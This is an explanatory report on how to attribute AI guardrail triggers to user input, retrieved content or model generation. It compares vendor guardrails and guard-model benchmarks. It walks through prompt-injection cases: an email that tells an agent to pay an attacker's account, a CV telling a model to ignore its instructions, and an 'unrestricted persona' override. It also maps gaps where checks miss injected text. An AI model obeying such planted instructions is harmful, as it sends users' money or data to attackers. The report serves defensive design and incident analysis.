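# Attributing a guardrail trigger to user input, retrieved content or model generation

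## What a guardrail trigger is, and five questions about its source

A guardrail is a check that inspects text or actions going into or out of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. When it finds something its policy forbids, it can attach a warning, block the text or action, or rewrite it. Companies use guardrails against problems such as violent or sexual content, leaks of personal data and attempts by outsiders to take control of the system.

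When a guardrail fires, the people who run the system usually want to know where the problem came from. The forbidden text may have come from the user, from a web page or email the system fetched, or from the model itself, unprompted by either. "Source" is ambiguous because it can mean the place where the check fired, the author of the text or the reason for the model's behavior, and these can all differ.

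### How a request passes through an agent

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On its own, it can only produce more text. An agent is a system that lets a model act. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, processes each output (for example, by calling a function the model selected) and puts the result into the next prompt.

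The deployer is the company that builds a product on a model, and it may also be the model's developer. Before any user arrives, the deployer writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the product's purpose and limits. The user then adds a message. From these two texts, the model generates either an answer or a tool call, a short structured text that names a program to run and the values to give it, such as a mailbox search for today's date. Software outside the model runs the program and appends its output, the tool response, to the conversation. The model runs again on the longer conversation and may make another call. This loop ends when the model produces a final answer for the user. Retrieved content is any text the system fetches along the way, including web pages, emails, files, search results and other tool output.

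OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. OpenAI reserves the system role for itself, so a deployer's system prompt is sent as a developer message. The application sets the role, not the model, so the role is a fairly good guide to the channel through which a text arrived but a poor guide to who wrote it. OpenAI's definition of the user role also includes any data that someone wants to give the model, and a deployer can send "assistant" messages that no model generated.

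Software converts all the messages into one sequence of tokens before the model processes them, with markers showing where each role's text begins and ends. Developers also intend the roles to indicate how much authority each message has. Under OpenAI's ranking, called the chain of command, OpenAI's instructions outrank the deployer's, and the deployer's outrank the user's. Tool outputs and quoted text have no authority unless someone higher in the ranking delegates it to them.

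Models learn to follow this ranking, but nothing in the way they work enforces it. David C warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. They only predict the next token. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models identify the speaker more from a passage's style than from the marker around it. A line in a stranger's email can therefore affect the model as though the user had written it.

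### Guardrails, triggers and checkpoints

Deployers cannot rely on the model alone, so they add checks outside it, and only these checks are guardrails in the strict sense. Many are classifiers, which are models trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden. Others are fixed rules, such as a limit on the size of a payment. When the main model itself declines a request, no guardrail has been triggered, although the user may see a similar refusal.

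A checkpoint is the place in the loop where a guardrail runs. Microsoft offers four for agents that customers build on its Foundry platform: the user's input, the tool call, the tool response and the final output. Where a problem surfaces depends partly on which of these the deployer has switched on. A malicious email might trigger a check on tool responses as soon as the system fetches it. Without that check, the problem might not surface until the agent makes a strange payment two steps later.

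A trigger is one event in which a guardrail judges that its policy has been violated. The judgment can be wrong. NIST notes that such detectors can themselves be attacked and may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor. A guardrail can also trigger without blocking anything. Microsoft's detector for prompt attacks returns one value for whether it detected an attack and another for whether it filtered the text, so a deployer can log suspicious material and let it through. Pydantic's documentation page for agent developers, *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, also describes redacting the text, having the model try again, and holding a tool call until someone approves it.

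### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Many of the triggers that are hardest to trace involve prompt injection, an attack in which someone writes instructions into text that a model will process, hoping to override the instructions it should follow. NIST classifies these attacks by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's primary user, who might tell the model to ignore its system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who can plant instructions in content the system will retrieve without ever using the system. NIST adds that the user is often the victim of an indirect attack.

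David C illustrates the indirect kind with a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate can do this without access to the recruiter's system.

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, when researchers assumed that the attacker was the person typing. An attacker can put instructions on a web page and wait for an assistant to read it. In their tests, instructions hidden from human visitors still affected Bing Chat, the assistant then built into Microsoft's browser. Email is a more active method, since the attacker chooses whose assistant will process the message. Attackers can also plant instructions in a passage that people copy from a website and paste into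 a chatbot. Greshake and colleagues count this as indirect injection, although the system retrieves nothing and the third party's words reach the model in the user's own message.

### A payment to Mallory

*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) discusses an agent that is told to pay Alice but may end up paying Mallory, the traditional name for an attacker in security examples. The example is easy to adapt to a mailbox.

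Suppose a user asks an assistant to read the day's mail and pay Alice's invoice. The model calls the mail tool, which returns the day's emails. One is Alice's invoice, with her account number. Another, from a sender the user does not know, contains a line telling AI assistants to pay Mallory at a different account. The model then generates a tool call to pay Mallory. The deployer's guardrail flags any payment to someone the user has never paid before, so it flags this call, and the payment is not made.

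Asking for "the source" of this trigger could mean any of five things.

| Question | What it asks | Answer in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Position | At which checkpoint did the trigger occur? | The tool call |
| Origin | Who first wrote the flagged text, whichever channel carried it? | The email's author |
| Cause | Without which part of the context would the model not have proposed this payment? | The email |
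| Authority | Did someone entitled to decide permit the payment? | Not authorized |
| Responsibility | Who must answer for the violation? | Disputed |

Position is the easiest question to answer, since the guardrail's own log contains it, but the answer is easy to misread. Here the model composed the tool call, but the part that set off the guardrail, Mallory's name and account number, came word for word from the email. The origin of that part is therefore whoever wrote the email. An analyst who sees only that the trigger was on a tool call may attribute it to the model, because the model generates tool calls.

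The origin and the cause are the same message here, but they can differ. If a colleague had forwarded the stranger's email, the colleague's message would be the cause and the stranger would still be the origin. The table also simplifies the cause. The user's request was necessary too, because without it the model might have paid nobody. The stranger's email explains why the payee was Mallory instead of Alice. Researchers test causal claims like these by removing or weakening one piece of the context and measuring how the model's behavior changes.

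Authority is a separate question from cause, and Ahad and colleagues built their study around the difference. A user can authorize an action without supplying every detail of it. Here the user never typed Alice's account number, so even a correct payment would depend on something in an email. That dependence is harmless because Alice's invoice supplies a number the task needs, and the user has already chosen the recipient. Both emails can affect what the model does with the money, but the user approved only a payment to Alice. A guardrail that triggered on every payment influenced by retrieved content would block the approved payment as well as the unapproved one.

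The email's author wrote the malicious instruction, the deployer let an assistant that reads strangers' mail make payments, and the model's developer trained a model that obeyed the wrong person. David C recommends a rule that would forbid the deployer's setup: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. How the law and providers' contracts divide the blame among the three is unsettled.

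### Three variants of the case

The guardrail in the example checks only whether the payee is new. It would produce the same trigger at the same position in each of the following cases, but most of the other answers would change.

**The user typed the instruction.** The user asks the assistant to pay Alice's invoice and to send money to Mallory as well, so origin and cause now both lie with the user. The payment is probably authorized, which would make the trigger a false alarm about a new supplier, but the user may not be the person entitled to decide. OpenAI gives the example of a sales assistant that the deployer has authorized to offer deals on the cars in a catalog, and of a user who tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for one dollar. OpenAI wants the assistant to refuse because the demand conflicts with what the deployer's instructions imply, and the user has no authority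 to override them. The user would also lack authority if Mallory's payment broke a limit that the user's employer had set through the system prompt, and trying to talk the model out of that limit would be direct prompt injection.

**The user pasted the email.** This time the assistant has no access to the mailbox. The user copies several emails into the chat, including the stranger's, and asks the assistant to pay what is due to Alice. All the text now has the user role, but the stranger is still the origin of the instruction and the stranger's email is still its cause. Authority is harder to determine from the conversation, because pasted and typed instructions can look identical. OpenAI's guidance covers a similar case, in which a user pastes an article on productivity that ends with a request to search the user's email for "SSN" and forward the results to an outside address. The assistant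 should help with the article, point out the odd request and ask whether the user meant it. More generally, OpenAI wants models to work out where unmarked third-party text begins and ends and to treat it as if it were in quotation marks. Responsibility changes because the user supplied the text, perhaps without reading it.

**The model made up the payee.** Neither the user nor any email mentions paying Mallory. The model fills in the wrong name and account, so the origin is the model. A search for the cause may find nothing, or it may find something innocent, such as an old thread containing Mallory's name, without which the model would not have made that particular mistake. Nobody authorized the payment. Because there is no attacker, responsibility falls on the deployer and the developer, and possibly on the user, if the user had agreed to check payments before they went out.

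These answers determine whom to warn or block, what to repair and how to judge the model. NIST lists two responses to a direct attack: acting against users who appear malicious and fixing the vulnerability. A deployer who applied the first to the original case would suspend the victim's account. That user needs a warning about the email, and the thing to repair is the assistant's ability to make payments while it reads mail from strangers. A user who pasted the email needs a similar warning. If the user typed an honest instruction, the guardrail may need repair. If the model made up the payee, there is nobody to block, and the remedy is a better model or a payment tool that checks the account number against the invoice. In judging models, OpenAI distinguishes between those that third parties mislead, those that make mistakes in carrying out a task and those that do harm by obeying a user,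 and it proposes different remedies for each. It also classes some harmful uses of a model's answers as human misuse rather than AI misbehavior, and handles them through action against the user's account. A safety team that counted all four payments to Mallory as successful attacks would be wrong about the invented payee and probably about the typed request, so its figure would be a poor measure of how well the model resists injection.

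## Where the check fired: how deployed systems separate inputs, tool results and outputs

A guardrail's log usually shows where a check fired, but vendors divide the agent's loop differently and use the same words for different parts of it. Microsoft classifies a web page that a tool has just fetched as a "tool response", while sample code from Amazon Web Services submits such a page for checking as "OUTPUT". To read a log correctly, an analyst has to know which checkpoints the product offers, which ones the deployer switched on, and how the deployer's code labeled each piece of text.

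### Microsoft Foundry

In Foundry, a guardrail is a named set of controls. Each control specifies a risk, such as violence or indirect attacks, the checkpoints where Foundry checks for it, and the action to take. A guardrail on a model can check user input and final output, but only a guardrail on an agent can check tool calls and tool responses. Microsoft still lists agent guardrails, including both tool checkpoints, as a preview. They cover only agents that customers build in its Foundry Agent Service.

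An agent's guardrail completely overrides the guardrail of the underlying model. In Microsoft's example, the model's violence threshold for inputs and outputs is High, so only the most severe content triggers it. The agent's threshold is Low, which flags anything of low severity or above, and the agent has no violence control for tools. Foundry therefore checks the user's queries and the final answer at Low, and does not check tool calls or tool responses for violence. An agent with no assigned guardrail inherits the model's. A developer can also name a different guardrail in a request's header, which, according to Microsoft, overrides the model's usual one for that request. An analyst can therefore conclude little from the absence of a trigger at a tool checkpoint without knowing which guardrail was in force. Deployers may also leave checkpoints off because each one adds roughly 50 to 100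 milliseconds of latency.

When a developer calls a model, Foundry returns the results for the prompt and for each generated answer in separate parts of the response. For hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, the results give a severity level and whether Foundry filtered the text. For prompt attacks and copied material, they give separate `detected` and `filtered` values. Customers can choose detection without blocking for models, but for agents a control that detects a risk also blocks. If the model's answer includes code that matches a public GitHub repository, Foundry can also return the repository's address and license, a possible clue to the code's origin.

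Foundry has two detectors for prompt injection, which Microsoft calls Prompt Shields. The user-prompt shield looks for attempts to get around the system's rules and runs only on user input. The document shield looks for instructions hidden in third-party content and runs on user input and tool responses. Microsoft describes the attacker as the user in the first case and a third party in the second, so a result from either shield also indicates who presumably wrote the text. Most other products do not offer this. In direct calls to a model, the reliability of that presumption depends on how well the deployer marks documents.

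### An untagged email in Foundry

Suppose the deployer of the mail assistant calls a Foundry model directly instead of building an agent. The deployer's code fetches the day's emails and adds them to the user's message, below the request to pay Alice. This time the stranger's email tells the assistant to ignore its rules, act as a payment assistant without limits and pay Mallory.

By default, Foundry checks the latest user message for the four kinds of harmful content and, if the deployer has switched on the shield, for prompt attacks. Developers can mark part of a message as a document by putting it between an opening and a closing `<documents>` tag, with three quotation marks at each end. Foundry can then check the document for indirect attacks and test whether the model's answer is grounded in it.

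The deployer in this case left the tags out, so Foundry receives one block of text with the user role, and the user-prompt shield examines all of it. The stranger's line fits Microsoft's description of a user attack, which includes telling the model to disregard its rules or adopt an unrestricted persona. If the shield detects the line, the result appears under the name `jailbreak`, and an analyst who relies on Microsoft's description will conclude that the user is the attacker. If the deployer adds the tags to the same email, the document shield can examine the line and report it as a third party's attack.

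A more polite email might not trigger anything. Microsoft lists the kinds of attack each shield recognizes, and only the document shield's list includes commands to defraud the user or steal data. If the stranger had asked for a payment to Mallory by the end of the day, the untagged sentence would look like an ordinary request from the user.

Tagging also has complications. Microsoft asks developers to convert line breaks and accented letters in the document into codes from JSON, a common format for structured data, so that its safety system can parse the text. Microsoft's example of this conversion puts an email in the system message. The default checks cover only the latest user message, so without tags that email would apparently receive neither the checks for user text nor those for documents. If the user pastes an email into the chat, the deployer's code cannot reliably determine where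 the tags should go unless the product has a separate box for attachments.

Foundry also offers Spotlighting, which re-encodes documents so that the model treats them as less trustworthy than the user's words. It is in preview, is off by default and does not work for agents.

### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock is an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service that lets customers run models. A guardrail attached to a model call checks the prompt before the model runs and the response afterwards. AWS's *GuardrailTraceAssessment* lists the fields in the call's trace, including `inputAssessment` for the prompt and `outputAssessments` for the response. The trace also has fields for the model's output and the reason for the guardrail's action, so an analyst may be able to read what the model generated even when the user saw only a standard refusal.

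A prompt can include the system prompt, retrieved text and earlier turns as well as the user's question. AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content* explains how developers can use input tags to choose which parts Bedrock's guardrails check. The guardrails ignore everything outside the tags. AWS suggests tagging only the user's question when the search results in the prompt come from trusted documentation. Without tags, the guardrails don't look for prompt attacks, but they run their other checks on the whole prompt. These rules apply to calls through Bedrock's InvokeModel interface. In the Converse interface, developers mark blocks of content instead.

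AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains why this filter needs tags. A bank's system prompt might tell the model that it is a banking assistant, and an attacker's message might tell it that it is a chemistry expert. These instructions are so similar that the filter cannot distinguish them without tags separating the developer's text from the rest. The filter therefore checks nothing if the developer forgets the tags, and it does not check the stranger's email if the developer tags only the user's question. In either case, the trace would contain no prompt-attack trigger for the email.

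Foundry's tags mark text as a document, whereas Bedrock's mark text to check, whoever wrote it. If the developer puts Bedrock's tags around the stranger's email, the filter may catch the instruction, but it will report a prompt attack, which AWS defines as a user prompt. AWS's "prompt injection" category likewise covers users who try to override the developer's instructions, which is only the direct kind in NIST's terms. AWS also advises developers to end the tag's name with a new random string in every request, because a malicious user who could predict the tag could close it early and put the rest of the message outside the checked area. Microsoft's delimiter has no such variable part.

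Developers can also check text without running a model by sending it to the ApplyGuardrail API. Every request must include a `source`, which AWS's *ApplyGuardrail* limits to INPUT or OUTPUT. According to AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), INPUT is for content from a user, and OUTPUT is for text that should meet the guardrail's rules for model output. A tool result fits neither description well. The response lists the policies the text violated, sometimes with the matching words, and gives the number of characters checked and the total. It does not include the `source`, so developers have to save it separately.

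On June 16, 2026, AWS released InvokeGuardrailChecks, an interface designed for agents, in seven regions. The interface doesn't block anything itself. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), the developer chooses which checks to run at each step, receives numeric scores and decides what to do with them. Each message in the request has a role, which AWS's *Concepts* says "labels the origin of the content". The role can be system, user or assistant. There is no tool role, even though AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* recommends the interface for checking text after a tool returns a result. The examples in AWS's *Sample code* contain only system and user messages. A developer who wants to check a fetched web page therefore has to label it as written by the deployer, the user or the model.

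It can also be hard to tell which message produced a score. AWS's *InvokeGuardrailChecks* returns the message number and exact location of each piece of personal data, but only a category and severity for harmful content or a prompt attack. If a developer submits a whole conversation that includes an email and gets a high score for prompt injection, the response does not indicate whether the user's request or the email was responsible. Submitting one message at a time would solve this, but the check would then lack the rest of the conversation as context.

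### Three sources and two labels in AWS's sample code

AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, an August 2026 post on the company's security blog, contains sample code for checking the inputs and outputs of an agent's tools. Strands is a toolkit for building agents. The code runs a check before the agent starts work on a request, before a tool runs and after a tool returns its result. All three checks call ApplyGuardrail through the same function, which sets `source` to INPUT unless the code specifies otherwise.

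The check on the user's message keeps the default value, INPUT, which is correct. The check on tool calls also keeps the default, so it sends arguments written by the model as INPUT. The check on tool results changes the value to OUTPUT, although the text came from a tool and is about to enter the model.

In the mailbox example, the user's request goes to the guardrail as INPUT, as does the date that the model writes for the mailbox search. The emails that the search returns go to the guardrail as OUTPUT. The model then writes a call to pay Mallory, and the name and account number in that call go as INPUT. An analyst who followed AWS's own definitions and took these values as evidence of authorship would wrongly conclude that the user wrote the payment to Mallory and that the model wrote the emails.

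The code uses `source` to select a set of rules. A comment explains that INPUT applies the guardrail's input policies and OUTPUT its output policies. The name is still misleading, and the choice of value may also weaken the protection. AWS's example configuration for the prompt-attack filter sets a strength for input only. If the filter does not run on output, the sample's check on tool results, which uses OUTPUT, would screen a web page for hateful content or personal data but not for injected instructions, which are more likely to appear in tool results than in user input or model output.

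Some details of the code would also make an incident harder to reconstruct. The shared function returns only whether the text passed and discards the categories and matching words. The check on tool calls skips any argument that is not plain text, so a payment amount sent as a number goes unchecked. When the user's message fails, the code replaces the conversation with the sentence "Request blocked by safety guardrail." and gives it the user role, so the guardrail's notice later appears to have come from the user.

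None of the three checks covers the agent's final answer. AWS presents the code as an addition to the model's guardrail, which administrators can require for every model call in an account. A developer who uses the sample could avoid the labeling problem by saving the tool's name and the point at which each check ran along with the result.

### Google's Gemini API

Google's API for its Gemini models reports blocked prompts and blocked answers in different places. If a filter blocks the prompt, the response has a `promptFeedback` field with a `blockReason`, and no candidates (Google's term for the answers a model generates). If a filter blocks the answer, Google Cloud returns a candidate that has a `finishReason` but no content, and leaves `promptFeedback` unset. The reason code alone is not enough to tell whether the prompt or the answer was blocked, because `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` can appear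 in either `blockReason` or `finishReason`.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists the response filters that customers can adjust, which cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Each filter separately scores how likely the text is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. In one of Google's examples, a blocked answer scored 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content but 0.43 for severity. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and later models, these filters are off by default, and a filter that is off returns no scores.

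A block reason applies to the whole prompt and doesn't show whether the user's words or an attached document caused the block. When the filter blocks text in a response, it removes that text. Unless another part of the system saved the text, an analyst can't compare it with an email to check whether the model copied it from there.

Google also sells a separate screening service, Model Armor. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* shows that developers give it one set of rules for prompts and another for responses, and that a blocked prompt has MODEL_ARMOR as its block reason. A blocked response has the same code as its finish reason, according to *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, part of the documentation for Promptfoo, a tool for testing AI applications. These responses do not identify the filter that matched, so the developer has to look in Google's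 logs or call Model Armor directly. According to the same documentation, Google's platform can skip Model Armor and continue when the service is unavailable. An unchecked prompt would then produce no block reason, just like a prompt that passed.

Model Armor can also screen calls to and responses from tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI systems to tools and data. Google Cloud supports this for only some of its own servers. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Agent Gateway*, Model Armor cannot screen prompts or responses that contain files such as PDFs on Google's gateway for agent traffic. A malicious attachment would therefore need a separate check.

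### OpenAI's Agents SDK

In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, guardrails are functions that developers write themselves, often using a second model as the judge. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a guardrail that triggers on the user's input stops the program with an error called `InputGuardrailTripwireTriggered`, and one that triggers on the output raises a matching error. Tool guardrails belong to a particular tool and can check a call before it runs or a result after it returns. They can let the text through, replace it with a message or stop the run.

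The coverage has gaps when several agents work together. Input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain, and output guardrails run only for the agent that produces the final answer, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*. If the first agent passes the mailbox task to another agent, no input guardrail examines what that agent receives. A tool guardrail could examine the emails, but only if the mail tool is a function the developer defined. Tool guardrails don't cover tools that OpenAI hosts or the built-in tools for operating a computer, running shell commands and applying code patches.

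Timing can mislead an analyst too. By default, an input guardrail runs alongside the main model to save time, so the model may already have used tools when the guardrail triggers. A log could therefore contain both an input trigger and a completed payment from the same run. Developers can change one setting to make the model wait for the guardrail.

OpenAI's example "Math Homework Guardrail" is supposed to stop users from getting help with homework, but a condition in the TypeScript version is reversed, so the guardrail would trigger on everything except homework. The resulting error would still correctly show that the guardrail triggered on the user's input, even though it should not have triggered.

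### Anthropic's API

Anthropic's interface has no field that identifies whether the input or the output caused a refusal. When a safety classifier declines a request, the response has the stop reason `refusal`, a policy category such as `cyber` or `bio`, and a short explanation. In the sample record in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the explanation is that "this request" could enable cyber harm.

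That request may contain far more than the user typed. Anthropic's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memories, connected services and search results, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for users of its apps. The deployer's own text can also cause a refusal. Anthropic has a refusal category for prompts that ask the model to reproduce its internal reasoning, and it advises developers to look for the offending phrase in system prompts and tool descriptions too.

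The amount of output before a refusal partly indicates what triggered it. If there was no output, the trigger must be in something the model was given. If the refusal came partway through an answer, the trigger could be in either the answer or the request. These cases can be hard to tell apart when the developer has asked Anthropic to retry refused requests on another model. If the developer isn't streaming the answer, a refusal partway through looks almost the same as one before any output, because Anthropic drops the unfinished text. The usage figures still differ, because they count the tokens that the first model produced. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model. Those turns contain no refusal, even though an earlier refusal is the reason a different model answered.

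Message roles can make triggers harder to attribute. The code in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* returns tool results to the model in user-role messages, and only the block's `tool_result` label shows how the text arrived. An analyst who counted these triggers by message role alone would attribute any caused by a fetched email to the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a separate role for tools.

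### The systems compared

| System | Where it can check | What the record contains about position | How the developer separates retrieved text | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Foundry | User input, tool call, tool response, output | Separate results for prompt and answer | Document tags in the prompt, or a check on tool responses | Agent guardrails and both tool checkpoints in preview |
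| Bedrock, model calls | Prompt and response | `inputAssessment` and `outputAssessments` | Input tags, which mark what to check and not who wrote it | Released |
| Bedrock, ApplyGuardrail | Anywhere the developer calls it | Only the INPUT or OUTPUT value in the developer's request | No value for tool results | Released |
| Bedrock, InvokeGuardrailChecks | Anywhere the developer calls it | Message number, for personal data only | No role for tool results | Released June 16, 2026, in seven regions |
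| Google's Gemini API | Prompt and response | `blockReason` for prompts, `finishReason` for answers | Model Armor checks on supported tools | Released; adjustable filters off by default on recent models |
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | First agent's input, last agent's output, function tools | Differently named errors for input and output | A guardrail attached to the tool | Released |
| Anthropic's API | Everything the model reads, and the answer as it is generated | Policy category, but not the side | `tool_result` blocks inside user messages | Refusals released; automatic retry by Anthropic in beta |

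### What a position proves

A record of where a check fired is good evidence that a particular guardrail, under its settings at the time, flagged the text at that checkpoint as violating its policy. It can also help narrow down who wrote the text. If a check on user input blocks a request before the model runs, the model cannot have written the flagged text during that run. The model could still have written the text earlier, because a user may paste in a previous answer and one agent's output may be another agent's input.

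The checkpoint where a guardrail fires does not identify who wrote the text that triggered it, even when the checkpoint's name seems to. AWS's blog post includes a placeholder search tool that returns "Search results for" followed by the model's query. Suppose a user asks about a forbidden topic, the model repeats the forbidden phrase in its query, and the deployer has switched on only the check for tool responses. That check will then fire on the tool's response, although the forbidden words came from the user.

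Results from several checkpoints can help narrow down where flagged content came from. If a guardrail found nothing in the user's message or the emails but then flagged a phrase in the model's tool call, the model may well have written that phrase itself. This inference depends on the guardrail applying the same rules at each checkpoint, which it often doesn't. AWS, for example, recommends a full set of checks on incoming messages, lighter checks tailored to each tool before a call, and checks on tool results that focus on unwanted content. In the payment to Mallory, the rule about new payees applies only to payments, so it could not have triggered on the email that contained Mallory's account number. Searching the emails for that number would reveal the connection, if someone had kept them.

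## What the classifier reads: the request, the response or the whole exchange

Two classifiers at the same point in the pipeline can receive different text. For example, one output classifier might receive only the model's answer, while another also receives the preceding conversation. What we can infer about the source of a trigger depends on the text the classifier received and what its developers trained it to detect.

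A request classifier reads only the text going to the model, before the model answers. A positive verdict means that something in that text violated the policy, but it doesn't show what the model would have done with the request. The violation may be in the user's message, or in an email or other text that the deployer's code added to it.

A response classifier evaluates the model's answer. A positive verdict means the answer violated the policy, but the forbidden text may not have originated with the model. If a user asks for a translation of an abusive letter, for example, the answer will contain abuse that originated with the letter's author. Some response classifiers also receive the request as context. This helps with answers that mean little on their own, but the wording of the request can then affect the verdict on the response.

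An exchange classifier reads the request and the response and gives one verdict on both. A positive verdict means there is a violation in the request, the response or their combination. A response classifier with context may read the same text, but its verdict applies only to the response.

### Llama Guard and WildGuard

In 2023, developers who wanted a guardrail could reuse tools built to moderate online posts, but those tools treated a user's message and an AI's answer the same way. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) made classifying each one a separate task, and believed they were the first to do so. They argued that the risks differ because users mostly ask for information and assistants mostly provide it.

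Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned from the smallest version of Llama 2, can check both user and agent messages. Its input contains a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction specifying whose messages to check. In one example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the agent suggests stealing one from a zoo. The correct output is "safe" for the user's message and "unsafe", under criminal planning, for the agent's. Together, the two verdicts show that the agent introduced the crime.

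*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) added a third label, for whether the model refused. In one example, a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. A model might answer correctly, or it might mistake the question for a request for help with violence and refuse. Both responses are harmless, so a label for harm cannot distinguish them. WildGuard reads the request and the response and outputs all three labels.

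Guard models are usually compared by F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision (the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly) and recall (the share of items that should be flagged that were). On its developers' own test set, WildGuard scored 88.9 for harmful requests, 88.6 for refusals and 75.4 for harmful responses. Llama Guard 2, which has no refusal label, scored only 53.8 for refusals when Rao and colleagues counted every response it labelled safe as a refusal. People also find harmful responses hard to label. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the three annotators reached 0.72 for refusals, 0.55 for requests and 0.50 for responses.

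### Guard models of 2025 and 2026

Papers on later guard models usually report separate scores for requests and responses. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares a family of guards from Alibaba's Qwen team with Meta's Llama Guard 4. *GLiGuard* (2026) presents a much smaller model, with 0.3 billion parameters. *RealGuard* (2026) tests several existing guards, including one from the games company Roblox. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes an output guard that runs behind a separate input guard.

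| Guard | Requests (F1) | Responses (F1) | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8B | 90.0 | 83.9 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 75.9 | 67.5 | *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* |
| Llama Guard 4, 12B | 65.5 | 64.4 | *RealGuard* |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.9 | 81.4 | *RealGuard* |
| GLiGuard, 0.3B | 87.7 | 82.7 | *GLiGuard* |
| HaloGuard 1.0 (input, 4B) and 2.0 (output) | 92.1 | 83.3 | *HaloGuard 2.0* |

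The rows are only roughly comparable, because RealGuard's averages give more weight to larger test sets and Qwen3Guard's use whichever of two settings scored better on each test. The request and response columns also come from different tests, which may explain part of the gap between them. Some test sets label both the requests and the responses in the same conversations. On two of these, HarmBench and WildGuard's, the 8B Qwen3Guard in its strict setting scored 100.0 and 88.9 for requests but 87.2 and 78.9 for responses. On a third, Aegis 2.0, it scored 86.1 for both. HaloGuard's developers found responses harder than requests on all three for guards of the same size.

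Qwen3Guard has two settings because people disagree about borderline cases. The guard labels these cases "controversial", and the deployer decides whether to treat them as unsafe. Treating them as unsafe raised the 8B model's score for requests from 76.0 to 91.4 on one test set, Aegis, and lowered it from 81.3 to 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation set. The Qwen team found that datasets disagree more about requests than about responses. The team suggests that some dataset creators let a doubtful request through, expecting a safe answer, while others prefer to stop it early. A product with more triggers on requests may therefore have a stricter policy rather than users who send more unsafe requests.

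With gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer writes the policy and supplies it along with the text to check. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that reason about the policy before giving a label. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*, they can classify user messages, model outputs or whole chats, so the developer also chooses what the classifier reads. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reports an F1 of 82.9 for the larger model on OpenAI's moderation set and 79.3 on ToxicChat. Other developers use both sets to test how well classifiers label requests. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better.

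### How often a harmful request gets a harmful response

The label on a request is a poor predictor of whether the model's response will be harmful. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models and used another model to judge whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Although 53% of the prompts were originally labeled malicious, only 3.66% of the 41,944 responses were judged harmful. The prompt and response labels matched in 50.46% of cases. Only 509 prompts got a harmful response from any model, and only 18 got one from all seven.

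The mismatch is partly due to differing definitions. About five-sixths of the malicious prompts came from two collections of prompt injections, which label a prompt malicious if it is an attempt to override instructions, whether or not it asks for anything harmful. The models were also fairly small, with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

Mishra and colleagues then fine-tuned five classifiers on these exchanges. Four of them had a precision between 46% and 49% when they read only the request, so more than half of the exchanges they flagged were safe. Their precision rose to between 58% and 64% when they also read the response. The fifth, based on Llama Guard 3, was nearly useless when it read only the request, but it performed best of the five when it also read the response. All five were trained on complete exchanges, so a classifier trained only on requests might do better than these did on requests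 alone.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic first used separate classifiers for input and output, then a single classifier for both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes an input classifier that reads only what goes into the model and an output classifier that reads only what comes out. Anthropic trained both on examples that a model wrote from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The forbidden content concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

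The input classifier evaluates the request as a whole. The output classifier updates its score after each token of the response to estimate whether the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops the response if the score passes a threshold. Each classifier reads one side of the exchange, so which classifier triggered shows whether the request or the response was flagged.

The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai, far too much for a real product. A later version, trained to block only chemical-weapons content, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In automated tests, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%.

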